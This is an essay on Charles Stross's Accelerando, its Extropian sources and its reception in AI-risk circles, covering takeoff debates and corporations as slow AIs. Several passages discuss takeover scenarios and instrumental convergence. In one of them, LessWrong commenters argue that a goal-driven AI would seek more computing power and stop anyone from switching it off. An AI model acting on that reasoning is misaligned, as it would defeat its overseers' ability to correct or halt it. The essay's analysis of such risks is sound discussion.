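# Charles Stross and AI-risk culture: the influence of Accelerando and the reception of his ideas

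## Who is Charles Stross, and what does Accelerando describe?

Charles Stross (1964– ) is a British writer of science fiction and fantasy. His novel *Accelerando* (2005) follows one family through the 21st century and beyond, as machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and takes over most of the solar system. It is about the singularity, a supposed point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes technological change too fast for humans to follow. The book has a following among transhumanists, who hope that technology will carry people past their biological limits. It also has a following among rationalists, a community that grew up around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and among people who work on AI risk, the danger that advanced artificial intelligence will harm or displace humanity. Stross rejects much of what these readers believe about the future. His influence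 on them is hard to determine because he and some of them drew on the same source, a 1990s mailing list whose members were discussing uploaded minds and self-improving machines years before his stories appeared.

Stross worked in pharmacy and computing before he made his living as a writer. He qualified as a pharmacist in 1987, according to Locus' *Charles Stross* (2005), and returned to university two years later for a conversion degree in computer science. Pharmacy did not suit him. In Lebkowsky's *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky* (2003), a question-and-answer thread on the online community the WELL, he said that he slept badly whenever he suspected he had poisoned somebody. He worked as a technical author, then as a web programmer, and later became the first programmer at Datacash, a card-payment start-up. Since 2000 he has lived by writing, at first mostly journalism about Linux and free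 software. His longest series, the Laundry Files, is about a secret British government department that fights Lovecraftian monsters. He was blogging by 2002, and much of his later argument with AI-risk readers took place on his blog.

### How he wrote the book

*Accelerando* grew out of Stross's years at Datacash. Boing Boing's *Charlie Stross's autobiography* (2009) quotes his account of being "stressed out for most of two years" and writing fiction at weekends as a distraction. On weekdays he dealt with problems such as a French bank's payment system that could take a customer's money and then lose the acknowledgement on a bad line between London and Paris. Twenty years after the novel came out, he told the news agency AFP that he had been trying to "bottle up all the future shock" of living on an exponential growth curve. The hero of the first chapter is under the same pressure and must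 absorb more than a megabyte of text and several gigabytes of audio and video every day just to stay current.

Stross wrote that chapter, "Lobsters", in 1998 or early 1999. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Stross, Charles* and the publication history printed in the novel both date its publication to the June 2001 issue of *Asimov's Science Fiction*, though Stross, posting on the forum Hacker News as cstross, recalled the year as 2002. Eight more stories followed in the same magazine.

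| Part of the novel | Stories, with their dates in *Asimov's* | Central figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Slow Takeoff | "Lobsters" (June 2001), "Troubadour" (Oct/Nov 2001), "Tourist" (Feb 2002) | Manfred Macx |
| 2. Point of Inflexion | "Halo" (June 2002), "Router" (Sept 2002), "Nightfall" (April 2003) | Amber, his daughter |
| 3. Singularity | "Curator" (Dec 2003), "Elector" (Oct/Nov 2004), "Survivor" (Dec 2004) | Sirhan, her son, and the reunited family |

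*Accelerando* is a fix-up, a novel assembled from stories already in print. Stross joked in Lebkowsky's thread that his American publisher, Ace, was allergic to the word, so the book was officially something else. The first draft took him five years. Ace published the novel in July 2005, and Orbit published it in Britain a month later. Stross also released the full text online under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and share it non-commercially if they credit him and change nothing. The story "Lobsters" had earned Hugo and Nebula nominations, and the novel won the Locus Award for best science fiction novel.

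### The story

The first part of *Accelerando* (Stross, 2005) has "takeoff" in its title, a term AI forecasters use for the passage from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI. They call a takeoff slow if it takes years and hard if it is sudden. The part opens in Amsterdam in the early 21st century, where Manfred Macx makes strangers rich. He thinks of inventions, patents them, signs away the rights and lives on what the grateful beneficiaries give him. A consumer group pays for his hotel suite and a Scottish band for his travel pass. He wears his computers, with 64 clusters in his jacket and glasses that show him news, while software agents filter and search for him. By the third story, this equipment holds so much of his memory that when a mugger in Edinburgh steals it, Manfred is left sitting on the cobbles with no idea what has happened.

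In "Lobsters" a voice with a heavy Russian accent telephones Manfred, claims to be an AI belonging to the KGB's successor, and asks for help to defect. It has taught itself English from children's television. Manfred hangs up and throws the phone into a canal. The callers turn out to be uploads, as Glenn (2022) explains in *HADRON AGE SF (42)*. An upload is a copy of a brain's mind that runs on a computer, and these are copies of California spiny lobsters that want to get away from humans. Manfred finds them a job crewing an automated space factory for an investor named Bob Franklin. He also wants them to have rights, because a rule that makes a copied lobster somebody's property would do the same to a copied human. In the background, the separated divisions of Microsoft have automated their legal work and create subsidiaries so quickly that tax demands arrive after the subsidiary that owes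 them has vanished. Stross later developed this into the idea that a company is a kind of artificial intelligence.

Manfred's other problem is Pamela, who recruits for the American tax authorities. She is his former fiancée when the book begins, and soon becomes his wife and then his ex-wife. Kirkus Reviews, in its review of *Accelerando*, describes her as pursuing him around the world with a huge bill for back taxes. Their daughter Amber is the centre of the second part. As a teenager she escapes her mother's custody by selling herself into slavery to a company she controls, a legal device of her father's. The company sends her to Jupiter, where she founds a small kingdom. An uploaded copy of her then leaves the solar system with a crew of other uploads in a starship about the size of a drinks can, whereas a living crew would need air, food and a far heavier ship.

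The travellers are heading for an alien router that orbits a dim failed star and serves as a node in an interstellar communications network. They pass through it and come out near a Matrioshka brain, a set of nested shells of computers that surround a star and use nearly all its energy. The builders have gone, but predatory financial schemes that outlived the people they served are among the things still there. The crew also find a reason why advanced civilisations stay at home. A mind used to the computing power around its own sun would have to leave most of itself behind to travel.

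When Amber's copy returns in part three, the same thing is happening around the sun. Machines have been taking the inner planets apart and turning them into computronium, matter rearranged to do as much computing as possible. The minds that run on it descend from human uploads, AIs and automated companies, and the remaining humans call them the Vile Offspring. They trade among themselves in Economics 2.0, a system too fast and complex for an unmodified human to take part in. A person who altered their mind enough to compete would no longer be much of a person. Amber's son Sirhan, whom her original self had while the copy was away, lives in a habitat floating in Saturn's atmosphere. Refugees collect there, including simulated people from history whom the Offspring have reconstructed and sent out. The family argues about whether to flee, holds an election over it, and eventually leaves through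 the router.

The last chapter centers on Aineko, Manfred's robot cat. Earlier, in Amsterdam, Aineko is a pet that Manfred unpacks and fits with fresh batteries. By the last chapter, upgrades have made it a superhuman intelligence that keeps the shape of a cat because people trust cats. The family learns how much of their history Aineko has steered. Human characters still appear on the final page, although Stross maintains that the species is extinct by then.

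### Where the ideas came from

Few of these devices began with Stross, as he acknowledges. In a second WELL thread, Newcomb's *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), he recalled joining the Extropians' mailing list, or an early successor to it, in early 1991 and getting "a lot of the ideas" in *Accelerando* there. The Extropians were a transhumanist movement. AFP reports that Stross remembered their list as a gathering of "interesting and very odd people" with a libertarian bent, preoccupied with self-improving AI, the singularity, space colonisation and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. In 2003 he described himself as a fellow-traveller who had no argument with the Extropians' goals but found some of their methods dubious.

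Some of those memories are more than thirty years old, but the list's archive supports them. In *Re: Stross's post-Singularity novels* (2002) he told subscribers that "Lobsters" dealt with extropian themes. Two weeks later, in *Lobsters by Charles Stross* (2002), the cryptographer Hal Finney recommended the story as the work of a list member and wrote that in places it read "like an Extropian chat room come to life". A trace of the debt also appears in the fiction, where Bob Franklin specialises in "extropian investment fields" and Manfred has known him for nearly a decade through a closed mailing list.

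Stross credits the idea of the singularity to the novelist Vernor Vinge. According to The Space Review, he explained that Vinge, in the early 1990s, foresaw scientists creating a superhuman intelligence, after which "the human era will be ended" and prediction fails. Stross had worked through the argument in *Re: The non-existence of posthumans* (2001), a post to the Extropians four months before "Lobsters" appeared. If intelligence is a computational process, or computation can emulate it, and engineers build a machine that thinks as well as a human, that machine can design another one, and extra hardware will make it think faster. Vinge called this weak superhumanity. It would greatly speed up invention and solve hard problems, but Stross did not consider it a full singularity. That also requires higher kinds of intelligence to be possible, beyond faster versions of our own, an assumption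 he called a "big leap of faith". A fast machine trying to improve itself would be more likely to reach them than human scientists would, and people would then understand the minds remaking their world about as well as the cat on Stross's mouse-mat understood his post.

The novel follows the two stages in the same order. Manfred lives amid change that is merely exhausting, and Sirhan later lives beside minds that nobody on Saturn can understand. Vinge seems to have approved of the book. *Accelerando I*, a post on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, mentions an interview in which he praised it as one of the few works of fiction to go beyond the singularity.

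The idea of uploading came from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Stross's 2011 essay *Three arguments against the singularity* lists Moravec's concept of mind uploading and Vinge's 1993 essay as things a reader must know before going further. In the 2001 post, Stross was cautious about how soon uploading might happen. He wrote that estimates of the brain's computing power ranged from 10^16 to 10^24 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and he thought Moravec was over-optimistic. The same post cites researchers in San Diego who had connected electronic neurons to living ones from a spiny lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, the cluster of nerve cells that drives its stomach. Stross called this apparently the first actual case of uploading. In his story "Lobsters", researchers in San Diego copy lobsters, beginning with that ganglion. The paper he cited dates from February 2000, at least a year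 after he wrote the story, so it cannot have prompted the first draft, but he may have known the laboratory's earlier work or revised the story before it was published.

The origin of the Matrioshka brain is clearer. Stross attributes the idea to Robert Bradbury, who refined it from the "Jupiter brain", a planet-sized computer that was an older favourite of the list. The biographical entry *Robert J. Bradbury* dates the idea to discussions in late 1997, with a detailed manuscript by July 1999. Both dates are before Stross published any of the nine stories.

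Bradbury's design reuses waste heat. A computer turns the energy it uses into heat, so a swarm of small computers near the orbit of Mercury can run on sunlight, and its heat can power a wider, cooler swarm outside it. The second swarm's heat, at a lower temperature, powers a third. *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, a post to the list from July 1999, estimated that nesting the swarms would raise the share of the star's energy put to use from about 30% to between 80% and 90%. It put the structure's capacity for thought at 1,000 to 10,000 trillion times that of the human population. By December, in *Reversible computing & MBrains*, Bradbury was matching materials to swarms so that each could orbit as close to the star as possible without melting. The outermost swarm would radiate at roughly the background temperature of space.

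"Computronium" is older still and comes from physics laboratories. Science News' *Computronium* (1990) used the word in its headline that February. Wiktionary's *computronium* quotes the article, in which the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli applies the name to his CAM-8 machine, which he saw as an element that could mimic any other. His colleague Norman Margolus used the word in a 1992 paper on the physical limits of computing. Eugene Leitl (1998) answered a November 1998 question on the Extropians list about the term's origin with a passage from Margolus, who expected a small chunk of computronium to outperform all the computers then in the world. By the time of *Accelerando*, the emphasis had moved from imitation to computing capacity. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2011) defines the novel's computronium as matter engineered by molecular nanotechnology to maximize computation.

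Stross also borrowed the book's way of telling time, a clock that measures the solar system's computing power in MIPS per kilogram and advances by orders of magnitude. He said in Lebkowsky's thread that he stole it from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, but he misnamed Kurzweil's book, which is *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The Stone City's review, *Accelerando* (2005), gives the correct title and finds the early chapters heavily indebted to that book. This borrowing may also trace back to the Extropians' mailing list, because Stross believes that Kurzweil "strip-mined" their conversations for his own books. AFP, which reports the remark, offers no other evidence for it.

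Fewer things are Stross's own. He came up with the names Economics 2.0 and the Vile Offspring, and with the situation they describe, in which the heirs of human commerce price humans out of their own solar system. The refugees at Saturn are also his addition, since Bradbury's posts deal with heat, materials and signal delay. The defecting lobsters are his too, regardless of what the San Diego laboratory contributed, as is Aineko. Stross (2003), in *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky*, explained that he altered "Aibo", the name of Sony's robot dog, to get "AI cat", and heard only afterwards that "Aineko" could also mean "beautiful cat" in Japanese.

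## What did AI-risk readers take from his novel and his blog?

Many of the ideas in *Accelerando* were already common on the Extropians' mailing list, so someone who writes about Matrioshka brains may never have read the novel. The strongest evidence of Stross's influence is a writer crediting him by name for an idea. A borrowed phrase is weaker evidence. Anyone who writes "Vile Offspring" or "Economics 2.0" has read the book or picked up the phrase from someone who had, but may have taken only the words. A shared image, such as computronium or uploading, is the weakest evidence, because the writer could have found it elsewhere.

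### Readers of the novel

Early reviewers recognised the book's ideas more than they learned them from it. In December 2005 a reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor warned that people who were neither hackers nor extropians would miss some of the references, such as one to the Thompson hack, in which a compiler secretly plants a back door in the programs it builds. The reviewer also corrected some details. In the novel, Chicago School economists scream when somebody solves the calculation problem, which is how to plan an economy without market prices, but that was the Austrian School's argument. Its posthumans huddle together for warmth, although computers need to get rid of heat. The reviewer also objected that bandwidth might explain why the cleverest minds stay at home, but not why less clever ones, such as the lobsters, never colonise the galaxy. The reviewer must already have known the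 material to raise these objections. The reviewer's reading group discussed the novel too, so it was circulating among people who already understood ideas such as uploading.

The philosopher John Holbo used both of Stross's coinages in January 2009 on the academic blog Crooked Timber. *Concluding Unscientific Posthuman to the Singularitarian Fragments* (Holbo 2009) called Economics 2.0 Stross's "most hilarious idea" and quoted the passage that explains it, in which a framework built on the traders' own desires and experiences replaces money. Holbo also gave an example of how hard influence is to detect, even for the person influenced. He had worked out a satire in which every American must issue bonds backed by their own body, and he credited the newspapers of the financial crisis for it. Then he realized that *Accelerando* had "half-scooped" him.

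Stross's vocabulary has lasted. Commenters on the 2025 LessWrong post *Accelerando as a slow, reasonably nice takeoff story* used the terms "Vile Offspring" and "Economy 2.0". But they, like Holbo, were discussing the novel. The terms would be better evidence of his influence if people used them in arguments about AI that weren't about the novel.

Some readers and bloggers also credit Stross by name. The LessWrong post presents the novel as a ready-made story of gradual AI progress, and the blogger Tim Boucher credits him with a "good" bit about corporations as slow-motion AIs. A statement from an AI researcher or company founder that the book had shaped their work would be more important evidence. None of the people quoted here says this, but such readers may exist without having written about it.

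### The 2014 exchange on his blog

Stross's blog also gave other writers a place to argue about AI. In February 2014 it ran two guest posts by the novelist Ramez Naam against the idea of a hard takeoff. Naam taught at Singularity University and found that people therefore assumed he expected a singularity soon. Other bloggers shared his posts within days, including in *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014).

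Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, disputed Vinge's picture of AIs that build smarter AIs in ever less time. He thought the difficulty of designing a mind probably grows faster than the mind's intelligence. His example had difficulty growing with the square of intelligence, a rule he borrowed from the fastest approximations in computational chemistry. Under that rule, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it has twice the team's design power, but its successor is only √2 times as intelligent as it is, a gain of about 40%. That successor is only 1.4 times as intelligent as its own designer, so the next gain is a factor of √1.4, or about 19%. The gains keep shrinking, and their product, 2^(1/2) × 2^(1/4) × 2^(1/8) and so on, approaches 2, so the first AI's descendants never become more than twice as intelligent as it was.

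Those figures come from a revised version of the post. In the original, the AI could design only a successor 70% as intelligent as itself. In both versions, the conclusion depends on an exponent that nobody had measured. If difficulty grew in direct proportion to intelligence, every generation would repeat the doubling, which would be a takeoff. With an exponent of 1.1 instead of 2, the total gain would be limited to about a thousandfold. Naam allowed for this when he wrote that there would be no takeoff unless the scaling was linear or very close to it.

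He also argued that hardly anybody wanted a conscious AI with a will of its own, since a car with opinions might refuse to drive into certain neighbourhoods. His other argument was that superhuman intelligences already exist and have not entered runaway self-improvement. "We call them corporations," he wrote. Intel used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped design the next ones. This loop helped drive Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computing power, but the time between doublings stayed roughly the same.

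William Hertling, another novelist and an admirer of Stross, answered on his own site. He agreed that a hard takeoff was unlikely and added that an AI would be slow to test improvements to itself. In his example, the first human-level AI needs 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas to test. If each idea takes ten hours of training, one hour of assessment and one hour of checking for damage elsewhere, a single round takes about 1.4 years, and the AI is too big for many copies to share the work.

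Hertling disagreed about what happens next. He argued that if computing power doubles every 18 months, an AI that needs 10,000 computers will fit on 100 of them ten years later and on one after another ten. People can copy it everywhere, as they have copied the best chess programs, so within twenty years one artificial mind becomes a civilisation of them, all thinking faster than humans and with motives of their own. Hertling counted that as a singularity, even without an intelligence explosion. He also disputed the claim that nobody wanted such minds. Governments and companies were spending billions on AI and brain research, and more than half of one conference audience had told him they would like to be friends with Data, the android in *Star Trek*. Several of the largest AI companies now openly aim to build general intelligence, which supports him on this point.

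Hertling's main objection was that people who hear the singularity is far off are less likely to prepare for it, when even a modest possibility would justify work on safety. Naam's arithmetic does not answer this objection, because it concerns how fast AI improves, not what people should do while they are unsure.

The essayist Gwern later attacked the arithmetic in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. A problem that is intractable in the worst case may be easy in practice if an approximate answer will do. The travelling-salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard example of intractability, yet researchers have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Naam also assumed fixed resources in his second post, but a capable AI could acquire more computers. Gwern also noted that AlphaFold 2 had since made great progress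 on protein folding, one of Naam's examples of a hard problem.

Naam kept citing his guest post on Stross's blog, for instance in a debate recorded in Gizmodo's *Is it time to give up on the singularity*. The blog clearly helped his argument spread, but it is harder to credit Stross with the content. Naam's long discussion of uploading, for example, relies on IBM's brain simulations and on a Harvard machine that slices up a brain to image it. In the terms used above, uploading is a shared image, even on Stross's own site.

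### Corporations as slow AIs

Stross compares corporations to AIs to worry people, whereas Naam made the comparison to reassure them. In the novel the comparison is almost literal, because companies run themselves. The automated Microsoft of the first chapter is an early case, and by the middle of the book the narrator reports that "Companies are alive, and dead people may live again, too." Stross also applied the comparison to real companies. After Scotland's 2014 independence referendum, he told an audience in Washington that joint-stock corporations might already behave as an AI would. The Space Review reported him saying that humans are interchangeable inside them and that the corporations' motives are often impossible to understand.

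Stross (2017) set out the full argument in *Dude, you broke the future!*, a talk given that December at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig. He called companies "very old, very slow AIs" and dated the invention of artificial intelligence to between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain began letting anyone register a company for a fee. He argued that a company is artificial, is treated by the law as a person, and pursues goals. It can replace any employee, much as a body replaces its cells, including a chief executive who harms it.

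Stross then asked what goals companies pursue, and borrowed his answer from the literature on AI risk. A paperclip maximizer is an imaginary AI whose one fixed goal is to make paperclips, which it pursues until it has turned everything in reach into paperclips, including people. Writers on AI risk also describe instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as resources and survival, as means to those goals. Stross argued that companies share a need for revenue. Whether a company makes beer or sells insurance, it must bring in money to survive, so it behaves partly like a money maximizer. He admitted that real companies are less single-minded than the imaginary AI, because they also try to expand and have to please whoever runs them.

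Companies can do harm together even if none of them is malicious. Carmakers, oil companies, road builders and insurers form what Stross called a paperclip-maximizing ecosystem, and about 1.25 million people die on the roads each year as a side effect. Regulation is the usual defence, and it has worked in some cases, such as seat belts and crumple zones in cars. But it fails when the industry's own people staff the regulator or when the law comes too late. The European Union did not require websites to warn visitors about cookies until 2011, when sites could already track people by other means. Uber had been operating for eight years before Europe's highest court ruled that it was a taxi service.

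The talk then became more speculative. Stross suggested that slow AIs had captured democratic institutions and that the votes for Brexit and Donald Trump were partly protests against this. He blamed advertising, which had funded the public web since 1995, for giving companies a reason to compete for attention by provoking fear and anger. His last example was a phone app that rewards users for mob violence, built by a company that is merely trying to maximize some quantity. A commenter on his blog doubted that any company would want this. Stross offered the talk as a polemic and said he had no solution.

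Stross was not the only writer to compare corporations to AIs. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, had already argued that corporations meet a standard textbook definition of an intelligent agent, and that people should worry more about living with them than about the singularity. A LessWrong post called *The UFAI among us* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI") describes companies as AIs built out of people. The novelist Ted Chiang argued in December 2017 that when Silicon Valley imagines superintelligence, it imagines unrestrained capitalism. *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017), a discussion of Chiang's essay on the forum MetaFilter, predates the Leipzig talk by more than a week. When a commenter asked who had copied whom, Stross answered that he had come across Chiang's essay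 halfway through writing his own text, and that he had been writing about the subject since 2010. A person who calls a corporation an AI may therefore have got the idea from Stross, Chiang or Kuipers, or thought of it independently, which is why Boucher's explicit credit to Stross is better evidence of his influence than the comparison alone.

### How good is the analogy?

AI-safety writers have answered the comparison in detail, usually without mentioning Stross. Their main reply is that humans still do a corporation's thinking. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in the AI-alignment wiki Arbital, grants that Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can split the work. Other tasks do not divide so well. If a company the size of Microsoft had needed to play Go in 2010, it could have done little better than hire the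 strongest player it could find.

For *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, simulated a company that picks the best idea proposed by its people. The quality of each idea varied around an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 20. He reported that a hundred people raised the average quality of the chosen idea by about 25%, and a thousand people by about 35%. With the spread he stated, the gains should be nearer 50% and 65%, but either way, the gains flatten as the company grows. Miles added that real companies do worse because somebody in charge must also recognise the best idea. In 2016 the program AlphaGo won a game against the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that human experts took for a mistake and that a committee of humans would have rejected.

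Companies are also limited in speed. Miles distinguishes throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, from latency, the time it takes to react. Hiring more people raises a company's throughput, but the company still cannot react faster than the people in it. He thinks this is a large part of why governments can control companies at all. Arbital adds that companies cannot redesign the human brains they rely on, and show little interest in even the modest improvements that are possible.

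These replies refute the claim that corporations are already superintelligent. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* reaches the same verdict using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between minds that are faster, minds that are better, and groups that are powerful because they are large. Corporations come closest to the third kind, though they fall short of what Bostrom had in mind. But Stross's argument requires much less than superintelligence. He calls corporations slow AIs, and his examples of failed regulation are companies that got ahead of the law while operating at human speed. If legislators needed eight years to catch up with Uber, Miles's point about latency is a reason to worry more about software, and Stross himself warns that the law will cope even worse with "true AIs".

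The two sides are more evenly matched on the question of goals. Arbital concedes that people who work for tobacco companies have done great harm, but argues that they would still balk at being turned into paperclips. Directors can go to prison, and an employee who commits a crime for the firm takes most of the risk and gets little of the profit. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of whether the law should treat AIs as persons, adds that courts can trace a corporation's decisions back to human agents and shareholders. In *Dude you broke the future* (2018), a MetaFilter user responding directly to the talk argued that companies also adapt to the society around them, whereas a paperclip maximizer ignores everything except its goal. These constraints limit how far a company will go, but they don't show that companies serve human interests within those limits. Most of Stross's examples,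 such as road deaths and addictive apps, fall within them.

Arbital's sharpest criticism is that people who call corporations "the real danger" are changing the subject, unless they have first shown that superintelligent AI is harmless or unlikely. Stross tried to show this in Leipzig, where he said he saw little evidence that self-directed AI was coming soon and little demand for it. But he spent only a few sentences on the point, and his argument has weakened since 2017 because companies now sell software agents that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves.

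### Companies without people

Miles excluded companies that use AI from his comparison because they would make the problem recursive. Yet *Accelerando* depicts such companies. Every reply that relies on the humans inside a corporation becomes weaker as the corporation replaces them. Stross noted in his talk that companies were automating their work "increasingly rapidly", and in "Lobsters", Manfred already expects people to be "obsolete as economic units within a couple more decades".

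Scott Alexander, whose blog Slate Star Codex had many rationalist readers, followed the same process step by step. *Ascended Economy?* (Alexander, 2016) starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a business-running AI, and each change raises profits. Then an automated fund buys the company, and its customers become the trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. The economy keeps growing but no longer serves anybody. In a minimal version, one firm turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to dig up steel, and the two trade with each other forever.

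Alexander doubted that this would happen. Companies form to satisfy human demand, so a closed loop would have to arise by accident, and he expected a superintelligence to arrive before the economy could change that much. He was more worried about control. A government can regulate a company because it can punish the people who run it. Once no people run it, he argued, regulating it becomes the same unsolved problem as giving an AI good goals.

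The scenario in Alexander's essay is very close to Economics 2.0, but he said that Nick Land, a philosopher of runaway capitalism, had inspired the essay, and he built it on the economist Robin Hanson's book *Age of Em*. He does not mention Stross, but he uses the word "computronium" and coins a matching word, "economium", for matter that maximizes shareholder returns.

The argument has since appeared in academic work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that small advances in AI could together cause humans to permanently lose influence over the economy and other social systems, without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile machine. They present this as a generalisation of earlier research on single systems by Korinek and Stiglitz in 2018 and by Brinkmann and colleagues in 2023. Their account of the paper's origins does not include Stross, so the paper too counts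 as a parallel and not as evidence of his influence. By August 2026 there were enough such scenarios for *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) to criticise them as a class, distinct from the sudden AI takeovers that Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had described.

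## Why does Stross reject the singularity, and how did its defenders answer?

Readers of *Accelerando* often took Stross for a believer in the future it describes, and on 22 June 2011 he published *Three arguments against the singularity* to correct them. He complained of emails from people who thought he was a "fire-breathing extropian zealot", and summed up his own view as "Santa Claus doesn't exist." He also rejected libertarian economics, because he thought it drastically oversimplified human behaviour. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) linked to the essay the same day.

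Stross had expressed similar impatience earlier, in remarks that Canavan (2008) quoted on a blog. He said that many writers had misunderstood Vinge's idea and used the singularity as "magic pixie dust" that could do anything.

Stross claims less in the essay than its title suggests. He admitted that he could not prove that a human-equivalent AI would never rapidly turn itself into something like a god, because he would have to prove that something nobody had really attempted was impossible. Instead, he guessed at how likely it was. A reader of *Stross on Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson's reply on Overcoming Bias, quoted another comment in which Stross said he was "not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen". He was mainly tired of enthusiasts who wanted to know exactly when they could leave their bodies behind.

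### Would anyone build a machine with a will of its own?

Stross argued that superhuman AI would have to come through human-equivalent AI, and that human-equivalent AI was unlikely. In his 2001 post to the Extropians, he had mainly doubted the next step, to kinds of intelligence higher than ours.

Stross reasoned that human intelligence comes from human physiology and persisted because it helped primates survive. He thought people who pay for a thinking machine want it to do work for them, so they will leave out laziness, emotional instability, a need for sleep and private motives. He did not want a self-driving car that argued about the destination or a robot housekeeper that watched sport all day. Naam made much the same point on Stross's blog three years later.

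Stross also raised an ethical obstacle. If a conscious program has rights, switching it off might be murder, and breeding such programs by trial and error might be genocide. He thought societies might restrict this research as tightly as they restrict research on human embryos. The novelist Karl Schroeder suggested a way around the problem, which Stross described and used in his novel *Rule 34*. Some people with brain damage project their sense of identity onto an outside object. Engineers might similarly build an AI whose sense of self is fixed on the human it serves, so that it perceives that person's needs as its own. Stross thought such an AI would be no more likely to improve itself for its own purposes than a person's right hand would be.

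Hanson found the essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". He wrote that most thoughtful believers in a singularity would agree that designers will make AI obliging and leave out human failings. The disputed questions were when AI would arrive, how fast it would improve, whether the growth would be concentrated in one place, and how fast the world economy would then grow. Stross's account of what customers want answers none of them. Hanson understated the disagreement, since Stross predicted no takeoff, fast or slow. But Hanson was right that Stross gave almost no reasons for that prediction.

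Some of Stross's own readers doubted that everyone would refrain from building a machine with a will of its own. One said he could name half a dozen people who would do it tomorrow if they could, himself included. A LessWrong commenter made a similar objection to the ethical obstacle, arguing that not everyone will obey a regulation just because it exists. These objections succeed because Stross's argument requires nearly everybody to hold back, so a few people who don't are enough to defeat it.

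Other LessWrong commenters argued that an AI doesn't need a self to be dangerous. A system can be very good at steering events towards a goal without humanlike emotions or any concern for itself, they said, and instrumental convergence still applies to it. An AI whose only goal is one person's health has reasons to acquire more computing power and to stop anyone from switching it off, even though all its purposes are its owner's.

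This is the best of the replies. It would not apply if Stross's obliging machine only followed explicit orders, but he wanted machines that "can take hints", and such a machine has to choose its own means. He later used the same reasoning in his 2017 talk on companies as slow AIs.

### Does a thinking machine have to resemble a brain?

The essay set off a wider dispute about whether engineers can build intelligence they do not understand. The Forbes blogger Alex Knapp sided with Stross, and Futurismic's *Singularity beef, day 2* followed the argument between Knapp and the transhumanist blogger Michael Anissimov. Knapp pointed out that much of human thinking was still unexplained, and that apes, octopuses and parrots are intelligent in ways that differ in kind from ours.

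Anissimov replied that people hadn't needed to copy birds to build aircraft, fish to build submarines or horses to build cars. That refutes the claim that an AI must reproduce the human brain, but Stross hardly held that view. In Newcomb's thread the next year, Stross said that real AI might resemble human intelligence no more than a Boeing 737 resembles a seagull.

Knapp had a better objection. He argued, according to Futurismic's *Singularity linkage*, that people who do not know the principles of general intelligence are unlikely to design an artificial one. The blog also noted a similar dispute between the linguist Noam Chomsky and Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research. Chomsky rejected attempts to recreate a system without understanding why it works, while Norvig thought that statistical analysis of enough data could get the same results. Language models have since supported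 Norvig's view, because their makers train them on enormous quantities of text and still cannot fully explain how they work.

### Uploads and simulations

Stross accepted that uploading is possible in principle unless the mind is separate from the body. He expected a religious fight over it far fiercer than the one over abortion. He reasoned that if a copied brain yields the whole person, there is no immortal soul, and believers would have to accept that their dead relatives are not in heaven.

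Several readers thought Stross underestimated how well religions adapt. One, a believer, wrote that Christianity has no fundamental problem with intelligent beings that lack souls, and that Christians had discussed dwarfs and other mythical creatures in those terms. A LessWrong commenter added that a secular country could develop the technology regardless of what churches elsewhere thought. Another replied that South Korea, one of the suggested examples, has many Christians. The religious argument is a reason to expect conflict and perhaps delay, but it does not show that uploading will never happen.

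Stross's other argument about uploading is that human minds evolved to run a body. He suspected that simulating the body and its surroundings would be harder than simulating the mind. He quoted Moravec, who compared an uploaded human among native AIs to a person in a deep diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. Futurismic quoted an essay by the biologist Athena Andreadis that explained part of the difficulty. Large areas of the brain interpret signals from the body and its environment, and without those signals the brain can misjudge to the point of hallucination, as when an amputee feels pain in a missing limb.

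LessWrong commenters replied that anyone able to simulate a brain could also simulate a body for it. Hanson conceded that unmodified uploads would probably lose out in the long run, but he cared about whether they would arrive before powerful hand-coded AI and, if so, how long they would dominate. LessWrong commenters also argued that people who could make one upload could probably make many and run them very fast. A large population of ordinary minds running at high speed might set off explosive growth before anyone built a smarter mind. Stross's points about the body show that uploading would be difficult and perhaps unpleasant, but they don't answer this argument.

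The essay last criticises Bostrom's simulation argument. Bostrom argued that if advanced civilisations run many detailed simulations of their ancestors, simulated people will far outnumber the originals, and a person alive today is probably simulated. Stross answered that people inside a simulation could not test whether they were in one, and he doubted that anyone capable of running one would bother with ancestors as primitive as us.

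Hanson replied that a small fraction of a vast population can still be a large number. To use invented figures, if humanity has 10^18 descendants and one in a million of them simulates a single ancestor, there will be 10^12 simulated people, about ten times the number of humans born so far. This answers the remark about primitive ancestors, but it does not make the argument testable, because the future population is a guess. In any case, as a LessWrong commenter observed, nobody treats the simulation argument as a reason to expect a singularity soon.

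### How to act on a guess

Stross concluded that it would be unwise to live as if any of these things would arrive in his lifetime. Anissimov, in a passage Futurismic quoted, wrote that getting the singularity right "pretty much outweighs all other concerns", because a bad one could kill everybody. The blogger at Futurismic agreed that a singularity could be dangerous but doubted that one was likely. He wanted the response to match the probability, and for the moment he considered asteroids more pressing.

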